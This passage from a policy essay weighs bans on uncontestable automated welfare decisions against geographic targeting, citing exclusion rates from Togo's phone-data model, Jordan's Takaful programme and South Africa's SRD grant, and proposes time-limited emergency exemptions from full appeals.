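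A ban on automated decisions that people can't contest could also leave more poor people out. In rural Togo, the phone-data model missed 53% of the poorest, and paying people in the poorest areas would have missed 61–67%. For the simpler rule to do as well as the model did without any appeals, its own appeals would have had to correct 13–21% of its wrongful exclusions:

(61 − 53) ÷ 61 ≈ 13%

(67 − 53) ÷ 67 ≈ 21%

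South Africa's appeals probably corrected no more than about 11%. A rule based on where people live is easy to understand but gives excluded people little to dispute.

Urgency can't justify a lack of full appeals in a permanent programme. Jordan has run Takaful since 2019, which is long enough to hire reviewers, survey the people it refused and publish its algorithm's weights. A law could allow a new emergency programme to automate without full appeals for a fixed period, say six months, if it keeps the records needed to reopen cases, offers another way to enrol and pays successful appellants what they missed. The exemption would have to end on a date set in advance, because temporary measures can persist. South Africa introduced its SRD grant as a temporary pandemic measure, and the grant's automated checks are still running.
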